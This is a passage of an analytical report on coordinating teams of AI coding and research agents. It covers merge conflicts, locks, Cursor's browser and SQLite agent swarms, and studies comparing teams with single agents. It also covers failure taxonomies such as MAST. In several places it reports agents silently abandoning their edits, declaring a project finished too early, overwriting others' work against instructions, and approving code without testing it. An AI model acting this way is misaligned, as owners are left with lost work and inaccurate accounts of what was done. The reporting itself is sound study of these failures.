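Most coding agents avoid interfering with each other by working on separate copies of the files, and a version-control program such as Git then combines their changes. Git can detect that two agents have edited the same line, but not that one has renamed a function while another has added a call to the old name in a different file. Those changes merge without a warning, and then the program breaks. In the test by Liu and colleagues, agents working on separate copies scored 36.3% on the libraries whose parts depended most on one another, compared with 70.9% for STORM.

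The shop can give each agent its own draft of the catalogue, but some things, such as the shop's bank account, can't be copied.

Agents may also deal with a merge conflict by dropping their own work. Chroma, a database company, has a group of agents that write and update a wiki, and an early version of the system used Git. Escriva's *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem* describes eight cases in which an agent abandoned an edit. In three, the agent gave up after repeated conflicts, and in four, it gave up because someone else had changed the page. The edit was actually unnecessary only in the eighth. One agent explained, "I'll skip updating the root page to avoid further merge conflicts." A skipped edit produces no error, so the system's owner could easily overlook the loss.

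### Message boards and notifications

On a shared message board, agents post what they are working on and what they have found, and read the board before choosing their next task. This adds little overhead and can prevent duplicate work, but agents can ignore the posts. Because the board is itself a shared file, two agents can also read that a task is free and both claim it. When Liu and colleagues relied only on instructions to keep agents out of one another's files, the agents often broke the rule and overwrote each other's work, and the team scored about the same as one whose agents had separate copies.

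The harness can instead notify an agent whenever something it has read changes. But if notifications go in both directions, the agents may never finish. Suppose one agent has to set $x$ to half of $y$, and another has to set $y$ to half of $x$. Each write triggers a notification, which triggers another write, and the numbers keep shrinking. Lyu and colleagues solved this by ordering the agents at the start and sending notifications only from earlier agents to later ones. The first agent sets $x$ once, the second responds once, and the run ends.

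### Actions that can be undone

Their system combines these notifications with a way to reverse actions. Before an agent changes anything, the harness saves what it would need to restore the old state. The change takes effect at once. If an earlier-ranked agent later changes something that the agent relied on, the agent gets a notification and repairs only the affected part. If two writes arrive in the wrong order, the harness undoes them and reapplies them in the right order. Payments and emails can't be undone, so they wait until every earlier-ranked agent has finished.

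In the example with the faulty services, the methods compared as follows:

| Method | Time | Version on the trial copy |
| :- | :- | :- |
| One agent after the other | 50.2 seconds | Repaired |
| No coordination | 31.8 seconds | Faulty |
| Locks | 53.1 seconds | Repaired |
| Optimistic control with a full restart | 63.7 seconds | Repaired |
| Notification and repair | 32.8 seconds | Repaired |

Across the ten pairs of tasks, notification and repair was 1.4 times as fast as working in turn and used 15% more tokens. In 5 of 100 trials, an agent received the notification but wrongly judged that it didn't matter. Without coordination, only 13% of trials ended correctly. The researchers designed every pair to conflict, so that figure doesn't estimate how often agents conflict in ordinary use.

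Chroma, by contrast, stopped undoing interrupted work. Its agents lock wiki pages, and an agent with older work can interrupt one with newer work, but the interrupted agent's finished edits stay. When that agent tries again, it finds those edits and continues from there. This suits a wiki, which is still useful when half-updated, but the shop would need to undo a half-finished order that had charged the customer without booking a delivery.

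### Cursor's twenty agents

Cursor tried several of these remedies in turn while building a web browser with agents, an experiment it published in January 2026. In the first design, the agents had equal status and no orchestrator. They used a shared file to see what the others were doing, claim tasks and update their progress. A lock was supposed to keep two agents from claiming the same task.

Lin, the engineer who ran the project, reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three and spent most of their time waiting. Agents held locks for too long or failed to release them. Some crashed while holding a lock, and others edited the file without taking the lock.

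Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of how much of the work was happening one agent at a time. If a share $s$ of a job can't run in parallel, then $n$ workers speed it up by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{s + \frac{1-s}{n}}$$

Taking the middle of Lin's range, twenty agents did the work of 2.5, so

$$\frac{1}{2.5} = s + \frac{1-s}{20}, \qquad s = \frac{0.40 - 0.05}{0.95} \approx 0.37$$

About 37% of the work was therefore serialised, or between 30% and 47% across the range of two to three agents' output. At 37%, even a thousand agents would do the work of only 2.7. To get the output of fifteen agents from twenty, Cursor would have had to cut the serialised share to under 2%. The law assumes a fixed job and no extra effort for coordination, so the 37% also includes time lost to crashes and forgotten locks.

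### Planners, workers and a judge

Cursor next replaced the locks with optimistic concurrency control, which was simpler and more robust. It protected the shared file, but no agent was responsible for the hard parts of the browser. The agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and work continued without progress.

The third design introduced separate roles. Planners created tasks, and each worker took one, finished it and submitted the changes without consulting other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue. Hundreds of agents wrote over a million lines of code in about a week. Lin told Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, that about 2,000 agents ran at the peak, with some 300 on each machine. Most changes merged without conflict, which Lin credited to planners handing out tasks that didn't overlap.

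*Towards self-driving codebases* (Lin) gives a longer account of what happened between these designs and the final one. An early version with one planner and a judge had to wait for its slowest worker. Cursor then gave planning and supervision to a single agent, which was overloaded. It stopped at random, did the workers' tasks itself and declared the project finished too early. The final design drops the judge and uses recursive planners. Each worker has its own copy of the code and sends one written report to the planner that requested the task.

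Cursor also removed an "integrator" that checked and merged all changes, because hundreds of workers were queuing for it. And it stopped requiring every change to be free of errors, a rule that had let a single typo halt the whole system while many agents rushed to fix it and got in one another's way. After that, small errors appeared and disappeared at a steady rate, and Lin recommends a final clean-up before release. The system peaked at about 1,000 commits (submitted changes) an hour.

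### The redesign of July 2026

Good planning eliminated conflicts only temporarily. In July, Cursor asked its agents to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. The old system, using Grok 4.5, ran into more than 70,000 merge conflicts in under two hours before the engineers paused it. One file had 7,771 conflicts involving 1,173 agents. A redesigned system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours and passed 80% of a test suite that the agents didn't know about.

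Lin lists the changes in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*. Workers had been handling conflicts badly, overwriting the other agent's change or abandoning their own, so a neutral agent now resolves them. When a file grows too large, the system blocks new changes to it while another agent splits it up. Cursor also replaced Git with its own version-control system. It made all these changes together, so we can't tell from the comparison which helped most. The gap was also smaller with some other models. After four hours, scores ranged from 11% to 77% with the old system and from 73% to 85% with the new one.

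The old Grok run made about 70 times as many commits as the new one in the same period. Most of those commits evidently redid or undid other agents' work, so commits and lines of code are poor measures of what a large group achieves.

### How good was the browser?

When Cursor announced the browser, its published code did not compile, according to the blog emsh.cat. Cursor soon added build instructions. Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, followed them and got a working window. Google's home page looked mostly right in it, apart from some unstyled buttons and a huge stray plus sign. JavaScript, which most interactive pages need, didn't work because an agent had switched it off while others were still building support for it. The agents had also used an existing library for some of the page layout, although the browser was supposed to be written from scratch.

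Oliver Medhurst, a former Mozilla engineer, was impressed that the agents could manage so much code. But in The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*, he called the result "definitely not a good browser engine, objectively" and said it was bloated compared with other independent browsers. Cursor never meant the browser for everyday use, and one of its engineers told Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today".

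A few days later, Willison reported that one engineer with one agent had built a solid basic page renderer in three days, with 20,000 lines of code. The two programs aren't equivalent, but the comparison makes it doubtful that a basic browser needed hundreds of agents. Cursor's experiment is better evidence that a large group of agents can work on the same code for a week without stalling the project.

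### The cost of keeping every agent up to date

One way to prevent stale reads is to send every agent the latest version of everything at every step, but this quickly uses a lot of tokens. Parakhin gives the example of five agents that share an 8,192-token planning document for 50 steps. Sending it to all of them at every step takes $5 \times 50 \times 8{,}192 = 2{,}048{,}000$ tokens, even if the document never changes.

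Computer processors have a similar problem, because each core keeps its own copy of data from the shared memory. When one core changes a value, the others get a short signal that their copies are out of date, and they fetch the new value only if they need it. Parakhin applies the same idea to agents. With $n$ agents and $W$ changes to a document, each agent reads it once at the start, and each change leads to at most $n-1$ further readings:

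$$\text{full readings} \leq n + W(n-1)$$

If the planning document changes twice, the five agents read it at most 13 times instead of 250, and those 13 reads take about 106,000 tokens. If it changes at every step, they might read it 205 times, and most of the saving disappears.

In Parakhin's simulations, the method saved 95% of tokens when changes were rare and 84% when half of the agents' actions were changes. The simulations used no language models and compared the method with a system that resends every document at every step, which many real systems already avoid. A processor core replaces its old value, but the old text usually stays in an agent's history, so the agent still has to base its next action on the new version rather than the old one.

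### What MCP and A2A leave unsolved

Two standards for connecting agents are widely used. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how AI applications connect to tools, data and services, and Agent2Agent (A2A) standardises how agents find one another and hand over tasks. Under A2A, each agent publishes a card that describes what it can do and how to reach it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Neither standard keeps shared data consistent. Both shop agents could use valid MCP calls to read a stock of 10 and write back 2, and only the ledger's own software could stop the second write. MCP's July 2026 version dropped built-in sessions, and according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, a server that needs to link one call to the next must now issue its own reference for the agent to send back. A2A lets agents cooperate without revealing their plans, which is useful between companies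 but makes it harder to notice that another agent's plan depends on an outdated number.

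## When do several agents do better than one?

Handoffs, locks and repeated reading use tokens that a single agent could have used on the task. Whether a team is worth those extra tokens depends partly on the comparison. If a shop owner has six agents research hedge trimmer suppliers with 15 tool calls each, she could compare the team with one agent that makes 15 calls or with one that makes 90. The team makes six times as many calls as the 15-call agent, so it may do better even if its work is badly organised. Only the comparison with the 90-call agent shows whether dividing the work helped.

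### One budget, five designs

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with the four team structures (independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid) on six benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four of the benchmarks, and eight on the other two because Anthropic had withdrawn one by then. With five designs, this made $(4 \times 9 + 2 \times 8) \times 5 = 260$ configurations. Every design had the same prompts and tools, and the same average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. A team of three therefore had about 1,600 tokens per agent, or roughly 1,200 words.

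| Task | One agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
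| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

The changes are relative to the single agent, so +80.8% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%. The average change over all benchmarks and team structures was −0.3%.

The agents' records show why the finance and planning results differed so much. A question about a company splits naturally into parts. One worker read the news and regulation, another read the company's official filings, a third looked at its operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent had to research these topics one after another and covered less. In Minecraft, making a diorite wall takes three steps: look up the recipe, move six blocks onto the crafting grid, and craft. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Only the third agent did necessary work,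 and the messages between them used up the budget.

Larger teams also spend more of their turns on each other. A single agent took about 7 turns per task, a centralised team 28 and a hybrid team 44. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to these counts,

$$T = 2.72\,(n + 0.5)^{1.724}$$

where $n$ is the number of agents. It predicts 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. With a fixed budget, each agent would soon have almost nothing left to think with. This says little about OpenAI's 10,000 agents, whose total budget was enormous.

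### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also fitted a regression, a formula that predicts a score from the model, the task and the design. Its two main terms for the size of the team are

$$0.040\,\log(1+n) \;-\; 0.236\,P\,\log(1+n)$$

where $P$ is the single agent's score on the same task, measured in standard deviations from the average. More agents raise the predicted score only if $0.040 > 0.236\,P$, which means $P < 0.17$. That corresponds to a single agent that succeeds about 45% of the time. Above this level, few failures are left for a team to fix, but it still has to spend tokens on coordination.

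On software repair, GPT-5-nano scored 5% alone and 35% in a centralised team, while Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 70% to 50%. The threshold fitted 94% of the combinations of model and benchmark on software repair and command-line tasks. But each score comes from only 20 tasks and could easily be 20 points too high or too low.

The evidence for this saturation effect is weaker than Kim and colleagues suggest when they call it their most robust finding. The 0.040 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the threshold could lie some way from 45%. When the researchers allowed for the similarity of results from the same benchmark, the p-value of the 0.236 term rose from 0.004 to 0.105, above the usual limit of 0.05. The single agent's score remained significant only as a separate term, which mostly shows that tasks that are easy for one agent are easy for teams too. The averages in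 the table also contradict the 45% threshold in both directions. Decentralised teams did better than a single agent on office tasks, where the single agent already scored 62.9%, and three of the four team structures did worse on command-line tasks, where it scored 34.4%. Whether the work splits into separate parts seems a better guide than the 45% figure.

The penalty on tool-heavy tasks has even less support. The benchmarks offered between 2 and 16 tools, and Kim and colleagues argue that dividing a budget among a team leaves each agent too little capacity to handle many tools. Their evidence is a negative coefficient (−0.096) for the product of the number of tools and a design's efficiency, meaning its success rate divided by its relative number of turns. Under the stricter test, the p-value rose from 0.002 to 0.205. The negative sign also fits their argument poorly. Taken literally, it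 means that efficiency helps less as the number of tools grows, which would count against the single agent, the most efficient design. The office tasks, with 16 tools, also produced much smaller losses than Minecraft, with four.

### What "17.2 times" measures

Kim and colleagues define two kinds of error amplification. The task-level measure divides the team's failure rate by the single agent's:

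$$A_{\text{task}} = \frac{1 - P_{\text{team}}}{1 - P_{\text{single}}}$$

Across the six benchmarks, a single agent succeeded 46.6% of the time, a centralised team 46.3%, and a team of independent agents 37.0%. The independent team failed about 18% more often than the single agent ($0.630 / 0.534 \approx 1.18$), while the centralised team failed at almost the same rate as the single agent (a ratio of 1.01).

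The trace-level measure produces far larger numbers. It uses the tokens in the agents' records to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. Relative to 1.0 for a single agent, the value was 4.4 for centralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams, 7.8 for decentralised teams and 17.2 for independent agents. The last figure can't mean 17 times as many wrong answers, because a single agent already fails more than half the time. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap to checking, because an orchestrator can compare results before combining them, whereas their independent design joins the answers together. A vote among the independent agents might have narrowed the gap, but the experiment didn't include one. In the regression, trace-level amplification had no significant effect of its own on the score (p = 0.658), so it is a poor basis for choosing a design.

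### How far the formula can be trusted

The regression has a cross-validated $R^2$ of 0.373, so it explains about 37% of the variation in results that it wasn't fitted to. A simpler version, with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reaches 0.360. The detailed measures of coordination therefore add very little.

The formula did better at ranking designs, and picked the best one for 87% of the held-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice. But when Kim and colleagues tried it on web research with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, it recommended the hybrid structure for all three, and another structure did better each time. AI companies have since surpassed these models as well, and now give agents budgets far larger than 4,800 tokens.

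An owner who can afford only a few copies of an expensive model might do better to use them as workers than as the orchestrator. In three tests with mixed teams, a weak orchestrator with strong workers beat a strong orchestrator with weak workers. For example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 directing Sonnet 4.5 scored 42%, compared with 37% for the reverse. The differences were only 2 to 5 points, and Anthropic's 2025 research system had the stronger model in charge, so this is a reason to test both arrangements rather than a rule.

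### The cost of splitting information

A team also has to bring together what its members know. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, measured how much performance this costs. They used 32 kinds of puzzle that one agent can usually solve, such as mazes, family trees and meeting schedules, and cut each puzzle into two halves, neither of which is enough to find the answer. Two copies of a model got one half each and exchanged messages. The tax is the difference between two average scores, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

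$$\text{tax} = s_{\text{one agent, whole puzzle}} - s_{\text{two agents, half each}}$$

The researchers tested 11 models from seven providers, with 50 runs for each combination. On average, pairs lost 28% of the single agent's score.

Part of that loss could come from the work of merging two partial descriptions, which is harder than reading one complete description. To separate this from the cost of communicating, Sun and colleagues also gave both halves to one agent:

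| Puzzles | One agent, whole puzzle | One agent, both halves | Two agents, half each |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Spatial, such as mazes | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 |
| Relational, such as family trees | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 |
| Constraints, such as schedules | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 |

On spatial puzzles, merging the halves lowered the score by 0.049, and having two agents do it lowered it by another 0.273, so 85% of the loss came from coordination. The share was similar for the other two types. The agents could reason well enough to solve the puzzles, but they stated facts that neither half contained, didn't ask for what they lacked, failed to write down a combined picture, or accepted an answer without checking it. In one run, a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent swapped rows and columns when it described the walls on its map. Its partner didn't question the list, and the two agreed on a route based on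 the wrong wall positions.

Adding four instructions, one for each of these habits, recovered about 38% of the loss (95% confidence interval 24% to 52%). Conversations also fell from an average of 18 turns to 16, though the messages were longer.

The weakest models lost around half of their score when working in pairs, and stronger models lost less. GPT-5 scored 0.994 alone and 0.932 as a pair, a loss of about 6%. Pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro slightly outperformed one agent on the constraint puzzles. But a strong model couldn't fully make up for a weak partner. GPT-5 paired with the much weaker GPT-4.1-nano scored between 0.71 and 0.76, depending on which model went first.

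These puzzles can show the drawbacks of a team but hardly any of its benefits, because they are small enough for one agent to hold in full and searching in parallel gains nothing. The experiment is a good argument against dividing information that one agent could have had. If the garden shop's purchasing agent knows the delivery dates and its customer agent knows what customers were promised, one agent with both lists should handle a late delivery better. But one agent can't always have all the information. A supplier won't give its private cost data to the shop's agent, and a million pages won't fit in one context.

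Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, while the facts known to only one agent each favoured the better one. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running on the other models tested did so between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

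### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

Several agents can do better than one when they search a large space and don't need one another's results. Anthropic's researchers gave 45 Claude Mythos Preview agents the same instruction to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which findings were valid and new. The researchers compared this group with independent agents on the same model, each assigned a part of the code to search.

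| | Coordinating agents | Independent agents |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |

The coordinating agents found about three times as many flaws per token, partly because they could search anywhere, while the independent agents had to stay within each project's core code. About half of the coordinating agents' 266 flaws lay outside the core. Counting only those inside it leaves around 133 for 27 million tokens, or 4.9 per million, and Anthropic calls the two methods comparable on this basis. That rate is still somewhat higher than the independent agents' 3.2, and it would rise if the tokens spent outside the core were excluded, but "about half" is too rough to show whether a difference of this size is real.

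Much of the advantage therefore came from the freedom to choose where to look. The experiment can't show whether the forum also helped, because the coordinating agents had both the forum and the freedom. A third group, free to search anywhere but unable to communicate, would have separated the two effects. The coordinating agents did build their own tools and specialise in particular types of flaw, which Anthropic expects to matter more in future.

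Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the larger search missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found. Together they found $266 + 21 - 12 = 275$. The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many flaws neither search found. Ecologists use the same reasoning to count fish: catch some, mark them, release them, and see what share of the next catch carries a mark. The coordinating agents had found 12 of the independent agents' 21 flaws, or 57%. If they found the same share of all the flaws in the core code that such agents could detect, the total there is about

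$$\frac{133 \times 21}{12} \approx 233$$

The two searches together found about 142 of these, which leaves some 90 undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because agents running the same model are likely to find the same easy flaws, which makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance. A project's maintainers shouldn't take 266 findings as a sign that the code is now clean.

Running the coordinating agents for longer might have been a better use of tokens than adding the independent search, even though the two methods' findings overlapped little. The independent search added 9 new flaws for 6.5 million tokens. The coordinating agents were still finding flaws at a roughly constant rate, and at that rate another 6.5 million tokens would have yielded about 64, though many of those would have been outside the core.

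Groups of agents are well suited to finding flaws because one agent's oversight doesn't spoil another's work. But when Anthropic asked groups of agents to build a fantasy game, where every part depended on others, the games were bad with every model and every form of organisation it tried.

### Have better models made teams unnecessary?

A single agent keeps everything in one history, and the better its model, the less help it should need. Kim and colleagues cite several sceptics of teams, including the company Cognition, which published the essay *Don't Build Multi-Agents* in 2025. They also cite a 2025 study by Gao and colleagues, which found that teams help less as models improve and that one strong model often beats a team.

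Scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, reversed that trend. If it had continued, teams of the strongest models in 2026 should have had little or no advantage left. The scores come from Anthropic's system cards, which report its tests of each new model. R&D World (2026) compiled those for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic slightly lowered the Opus 4.6 scores after finding that some answers came from unintended shortcuts.

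| Model | One agent | Team | Reduction in failures |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7% | 86.6% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% | 27% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% | 44% |

The team's advantage grew from 2.8 points to 5.3, although every agent working alone was far above the supposed 45% threshold. Better harnesses may explain some of the increase. According to Natural20's newsletter *mythos 5 just got released*, the Mythos 5 team used asynchronous workers, so its lead agent presumably didn't have to wait for a whole batch of them to finish, as the lead agent did in 2025.

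Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents equal token budgets. A team with a larger budget may beat a single agent at a level where a team with an equal budget would lose, so the BrowseComp scores don't refute the threshold. But even with equal budgets, teams helped the newer models in Kim and colleagues' own web research tests. The best team raised GPT-5.2's score from 45% to 48%, Gemini 3 Pro's from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 34% to 48%.

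A new model working alone can outperform a team of older ones, as sceptics say. Steel.dev reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 90.8% as a single agent in July 2026, compared with 88.5% for the Opus 4.8 team. It could use up to 10 million tokens, about 2,000 times the average in Kim and colleagues' tests, and the harness condensed its history whenever it reached 200,000 tokens. A single agent can therefore now work through far more material than fits in its context, a task that used to be one of the main reasons to use a team. LLM Reference lists a similar single-agent score, 90.4%, for OpenAI's Sol that month. Neither reached the 93.3% that the Mythos 5 team scored in June. Replacing a team of older agents with one newer agent may be the simpler improvement, but the newer model might still gain from a team of its own.

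In programming, whether a team helps may depend more on the size of the job than on the strength of the model. Kim and colleagues' software tasks each involved repairing a single fault, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly worse in its best team (70%) than alone (75%). In the STORM experiment, the task was to write whole libraries, and a team running on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat a single agent by 16 points. Different agents can write different parts of a library at once, while a single fault often has one cause and needs one small change.

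Teams can also be worth using when they are no more accurate than a single agent, because they finish sooner. Natural20 reports that, for any given waiting time, Anthropic's browsing teams scored at least as well as single agents. This comparison is based on time rather than tokens, and several agents working at once can use more tokens in the same time. The shop's owner might pay for that speed if a supplier's offer expires at noon, but could otherwise leave a single agent to do the research overnight.

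## Why do agents with the same goal fail to coordinate?

Suppose the garden shop's orchestrator asks four workers to prepare the spring catalogue. One collects the suppliers' prices, one writes the descriptions, one lays out the pages, and one checks the result. They share a goal, and each can do its own task, but the catalogue can still go wrong in several ways:

- Unclear roles: the instructions don't mention delivery charges, so each worker leaves them to the others.
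- Information not passed on: a supplier's page warns that the red wheelbarrow is about to go out of production. The price worker's task is to return prices, so it returns the price and omits the warning.
- Unchecked assumptions: the supplier's prices exclude tax, but the layout worker treats them as final and prints them unchanged.
- Work done twice: the description worker and the layout worker both write captions for the photographs.
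- Stopping early: the description worker reports that it has finished after 60 of the 80 products.
- Poor final checks: the checker confirms that every product has a price, but never compares a price with its source.

A stronger model might not stop at 60 products, but most of the other faults arise between workers, when one has something that another needs. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on agents' failures, links such faults to the way people set up language-model agents, assigning roles in ordinary sentences and leaving the rules for exchanging messages mostly unstated.

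### Fourteen types of failure

The usual starting point for classifying these failures is a taxonomy called MAST. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected more than 1,600 traces, or records of runs, from seven open-source systems. One of these is ChatDev, which imitates a software company, with agents as executives, programmers and reviewers. From a close reading of 150 traces, the researchers derived 14 types of failure in three groups:

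| Group | Types of failure |
| :- | :- |
| System design | An agent disobeys the task, disobeys its role, repeats finished steps, loses the conversation history, or doesn't recognise when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent restarts the conversation, doesn't ask about something unclear, drifts off the task, withholds information, ignores another agent's input, or acts against its own reasoning |
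| Checking | The run ends too early, the check is missing or incomplete, or the check is wrong |

In one trace, a supervising agent kept trying to log in to an app with the wrong kind of username. The agent that operated the app had documentation specifying the right kind, but it reported only that the login had failed. The supervisor didn't ask why, and eventually gave up. In another case, ChatDev's reviewers approved a chess program because the code compiled, without testing whether it followed the rules of chess.

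People who applied the 14 labels to the same traces agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. If two annotators would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.88 means they agreed 94% of the time. That figure is for human annotators only, but a language model labelled most of the 1,600 traces, and its kappa with people was lower, at 0.77. In tests for *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite for evaluating multi-agent systems, judging models disagreed about the exact type of failure even when they had the same inputs and definitions. The list of failure types is therefore more reliable than any count of how often each occurs.

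Articles about agents often quote another result from the same work, that multi-agent systems fail between 41% and 87% of the time. These are the lowest and highest failure rates among the systems tested, which ran on 2024 models such as GPT-4o. Cemri and colleagues warn that the rates aren't comparable, because each system was tested on its own benchmark. A system that fails at 87% of hard tasks might complete nearly all of the easier tasks that another system attempted. The range also doesn't show how often companies' agents fail today, since those agents run on newer models and companies choose tasks that agents can do.

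The types themselves are less dated. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies them to newer models that carry out multi-step investigations. Of all the types, wrong checks best separated failed runs from successful ones. They appeared in 66% of failures and 14% of successes with Gemini 3 Flash, and in 94% of failures and 50% of successes with the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Part of this gap follows from the definition, because any check that approves a wrong answer counts as a wrong check.

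Some types of coordination failure depend on how the system is built. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), lost history, restarted conversations and repeated steps require that the agents share one process, and don't arise in the same form when each agent keeps its own context.

### Debates that don't correct the mistake

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied a narrower form of teamwork, in which several agents debate the same question. In most debates, each agent first answered alone, then received the others' answers, explanations and stated confidence and could revise its own answer, for up to five rounds. Teams usually had three, five or seven agents and worked on problems in finance, medicine, ethics, general knowledge and programming. The agents ran on open models, most of them small.

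Of 7,300 attempts, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those had lasted more than one round. A language model sorted the errors in these 3,211 debates into six broad categories: reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery, coordination, and the use of tools and evidence. A debate could have several kinds of error. Failures to recover from a mistake appeared in 94.9% of the debates and consensus failures in 83.4%. The most common specific types were:

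- keeping a wrong framing of the question after a correction (1,993 debates, or 62.1%);
- agreeing too early (1,913, or 59.6%);
- a failure by the moderator or supervisor (1,379, or 42.9%).

Nearly all the failed debates contained a failure to recover, which is unsurprising because a group that recovers ends up with the right answer. The comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative. Of the successful debates, 91.2% also contained at least one error, and reasoning errors occurred in 35% of both groups. But agents agreed too early in 71% of failures and 20% of successes, and a wrong framing persisted in 60% of failures and 8% of successes. These gaps are probably somewhat too large, because the labelling instructions for the failed debates presupposed failure, while those for the successful ones hid the outcome.

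The agents' answers are a more direct measure. Across the six sets of questions outside programming, the first-round majority was wrong in 61% of debates, and about a third of those groups later reached the right answer. When the majority started out right, about 9% of groups abandoned the right answer. Overall, debate raised the share of right answers from 39% to 56%. It helped most with medical questions, where the agents could consult textbooks. On ethics questions, it lowered the share of right answers from about 71% to 62%. In 29% of the ethics debates, agents in the minority started with the right answer but failed to change the outcome, and such agents won the others over in only 2%.

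Nechepurenko and Shuvalov saw similar failures when agents forecast the outcomes of prediction markets. In one case, criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another, the later stages of a pipeline produced a confident probability without checking that the earlier stages had found any real evidence.

### What users of open-source systems report

Debates leave out most of what can go wrong with files, tools and long tasks. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ur Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) instead examines problems that developers and users reported. The study began with 22,848 closed reports from 21 projects, including AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. A language model narrowed these to 2,335, and manual review left 944 that concerned multi-agent systems.

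Running and coordinating agents was the largest category, with 22.0% of the reports. It included 62 reports of failed coordination or handoffs and 40 of steps that ran in the wrong order. Memory and shared state followed with 14.7%, including 42 reports of lost context and 36 of agents working from inconsistent versions of the same information. Another 13.2% were requests for new features rather than faults.

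Many of the reports describe failures like those in the catalogue example. One team of CrewAI agents did its work twice in every run. A chain of agents in Flowise stopped after the first agent. In PraisonAI, tasks repeated in a loop, so the agent that should have combined the results never started. Another PraisonAI team kept using the placeholder address example.com instead of the one its user had specified.

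Many of these faults lie in the harness rather than the model. In another PraisonAI report, an agent received a handoff with no task in it because the harness had added the user's message to the history too late. A better model could at most have noticed that the task was missing. Some of the fixes are also in the harness. For instance, an AutoGen developer proposed ending conversations with a function call instead of waiting for the model to write a particular closing word.

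Ur Rehman and colleagues put only 2.6% of the reports under communication between agents, but misunderstandings may be more common than that because people mostly report what they notice. A catalogue with untaxed prices looks finished, so its error is easier to miss than an endless loop. The researchers could also identify a cause for only 57% of the reports and a solution for 45%.

The two newer studies overlap with the older taxonomy as follows:

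| Problem | Cemri and colleagues | Pitre and colleagues | Ur Rehman and colleagues |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Information lost or unused | Lost history, withheld information, ignored input | Corrections ignored, correct minority answers suppressed | Context lost from memory (42 reports) |
| Stopping at the wrong time | Ending too early, not recognising when to stop | Agreeing too early (59.6% of failed debates) | Early stops, endless loops, failures to stop |
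| Work done twice | Repeated steps | Not a main category | Duplicated tasks (4 reports) |
| Poor checks | Missing, incomplete or wrong checks | Agreement without verification (32.8%) | Not a main category |

Pitre and colleagues knew the older taxonomy, so their agreement with it isn't fully independent. Ur Rehman and colleagues built their categories from the individual reports, and those categories still included lost information and faulty stopping.

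### Eighty agents and one game

All three studies classify runs after they finish. Anthropic instead varied the group size, the model and the instructions in the experiment where agents had to build a fantasy game. Groups of 10 to 80 agents worked for 12 hours, each agent on its own virtual machine, with a shared forum and code repository. The five models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

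Under the simplest of the three prompts, the agents were to form teams and work together. Another prompt specified the kinds of team, such as core programming, artistic direction and play-testing. Under the last, one agent was the chief executive and the others were to take assignments from it. The choice of prompt made little difference. The games all had confusing interfaces and a pace unsuited to human players.

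The models did differ in how their agents worked together. One of Anthropic's two measures was the share of pull requests, or submitted changes, that ended up in the common program. The other was how much the agents worked on the same files. If $w_{f}$ is the share of file $f$ that an agent wrote itself, its code-sharing score is

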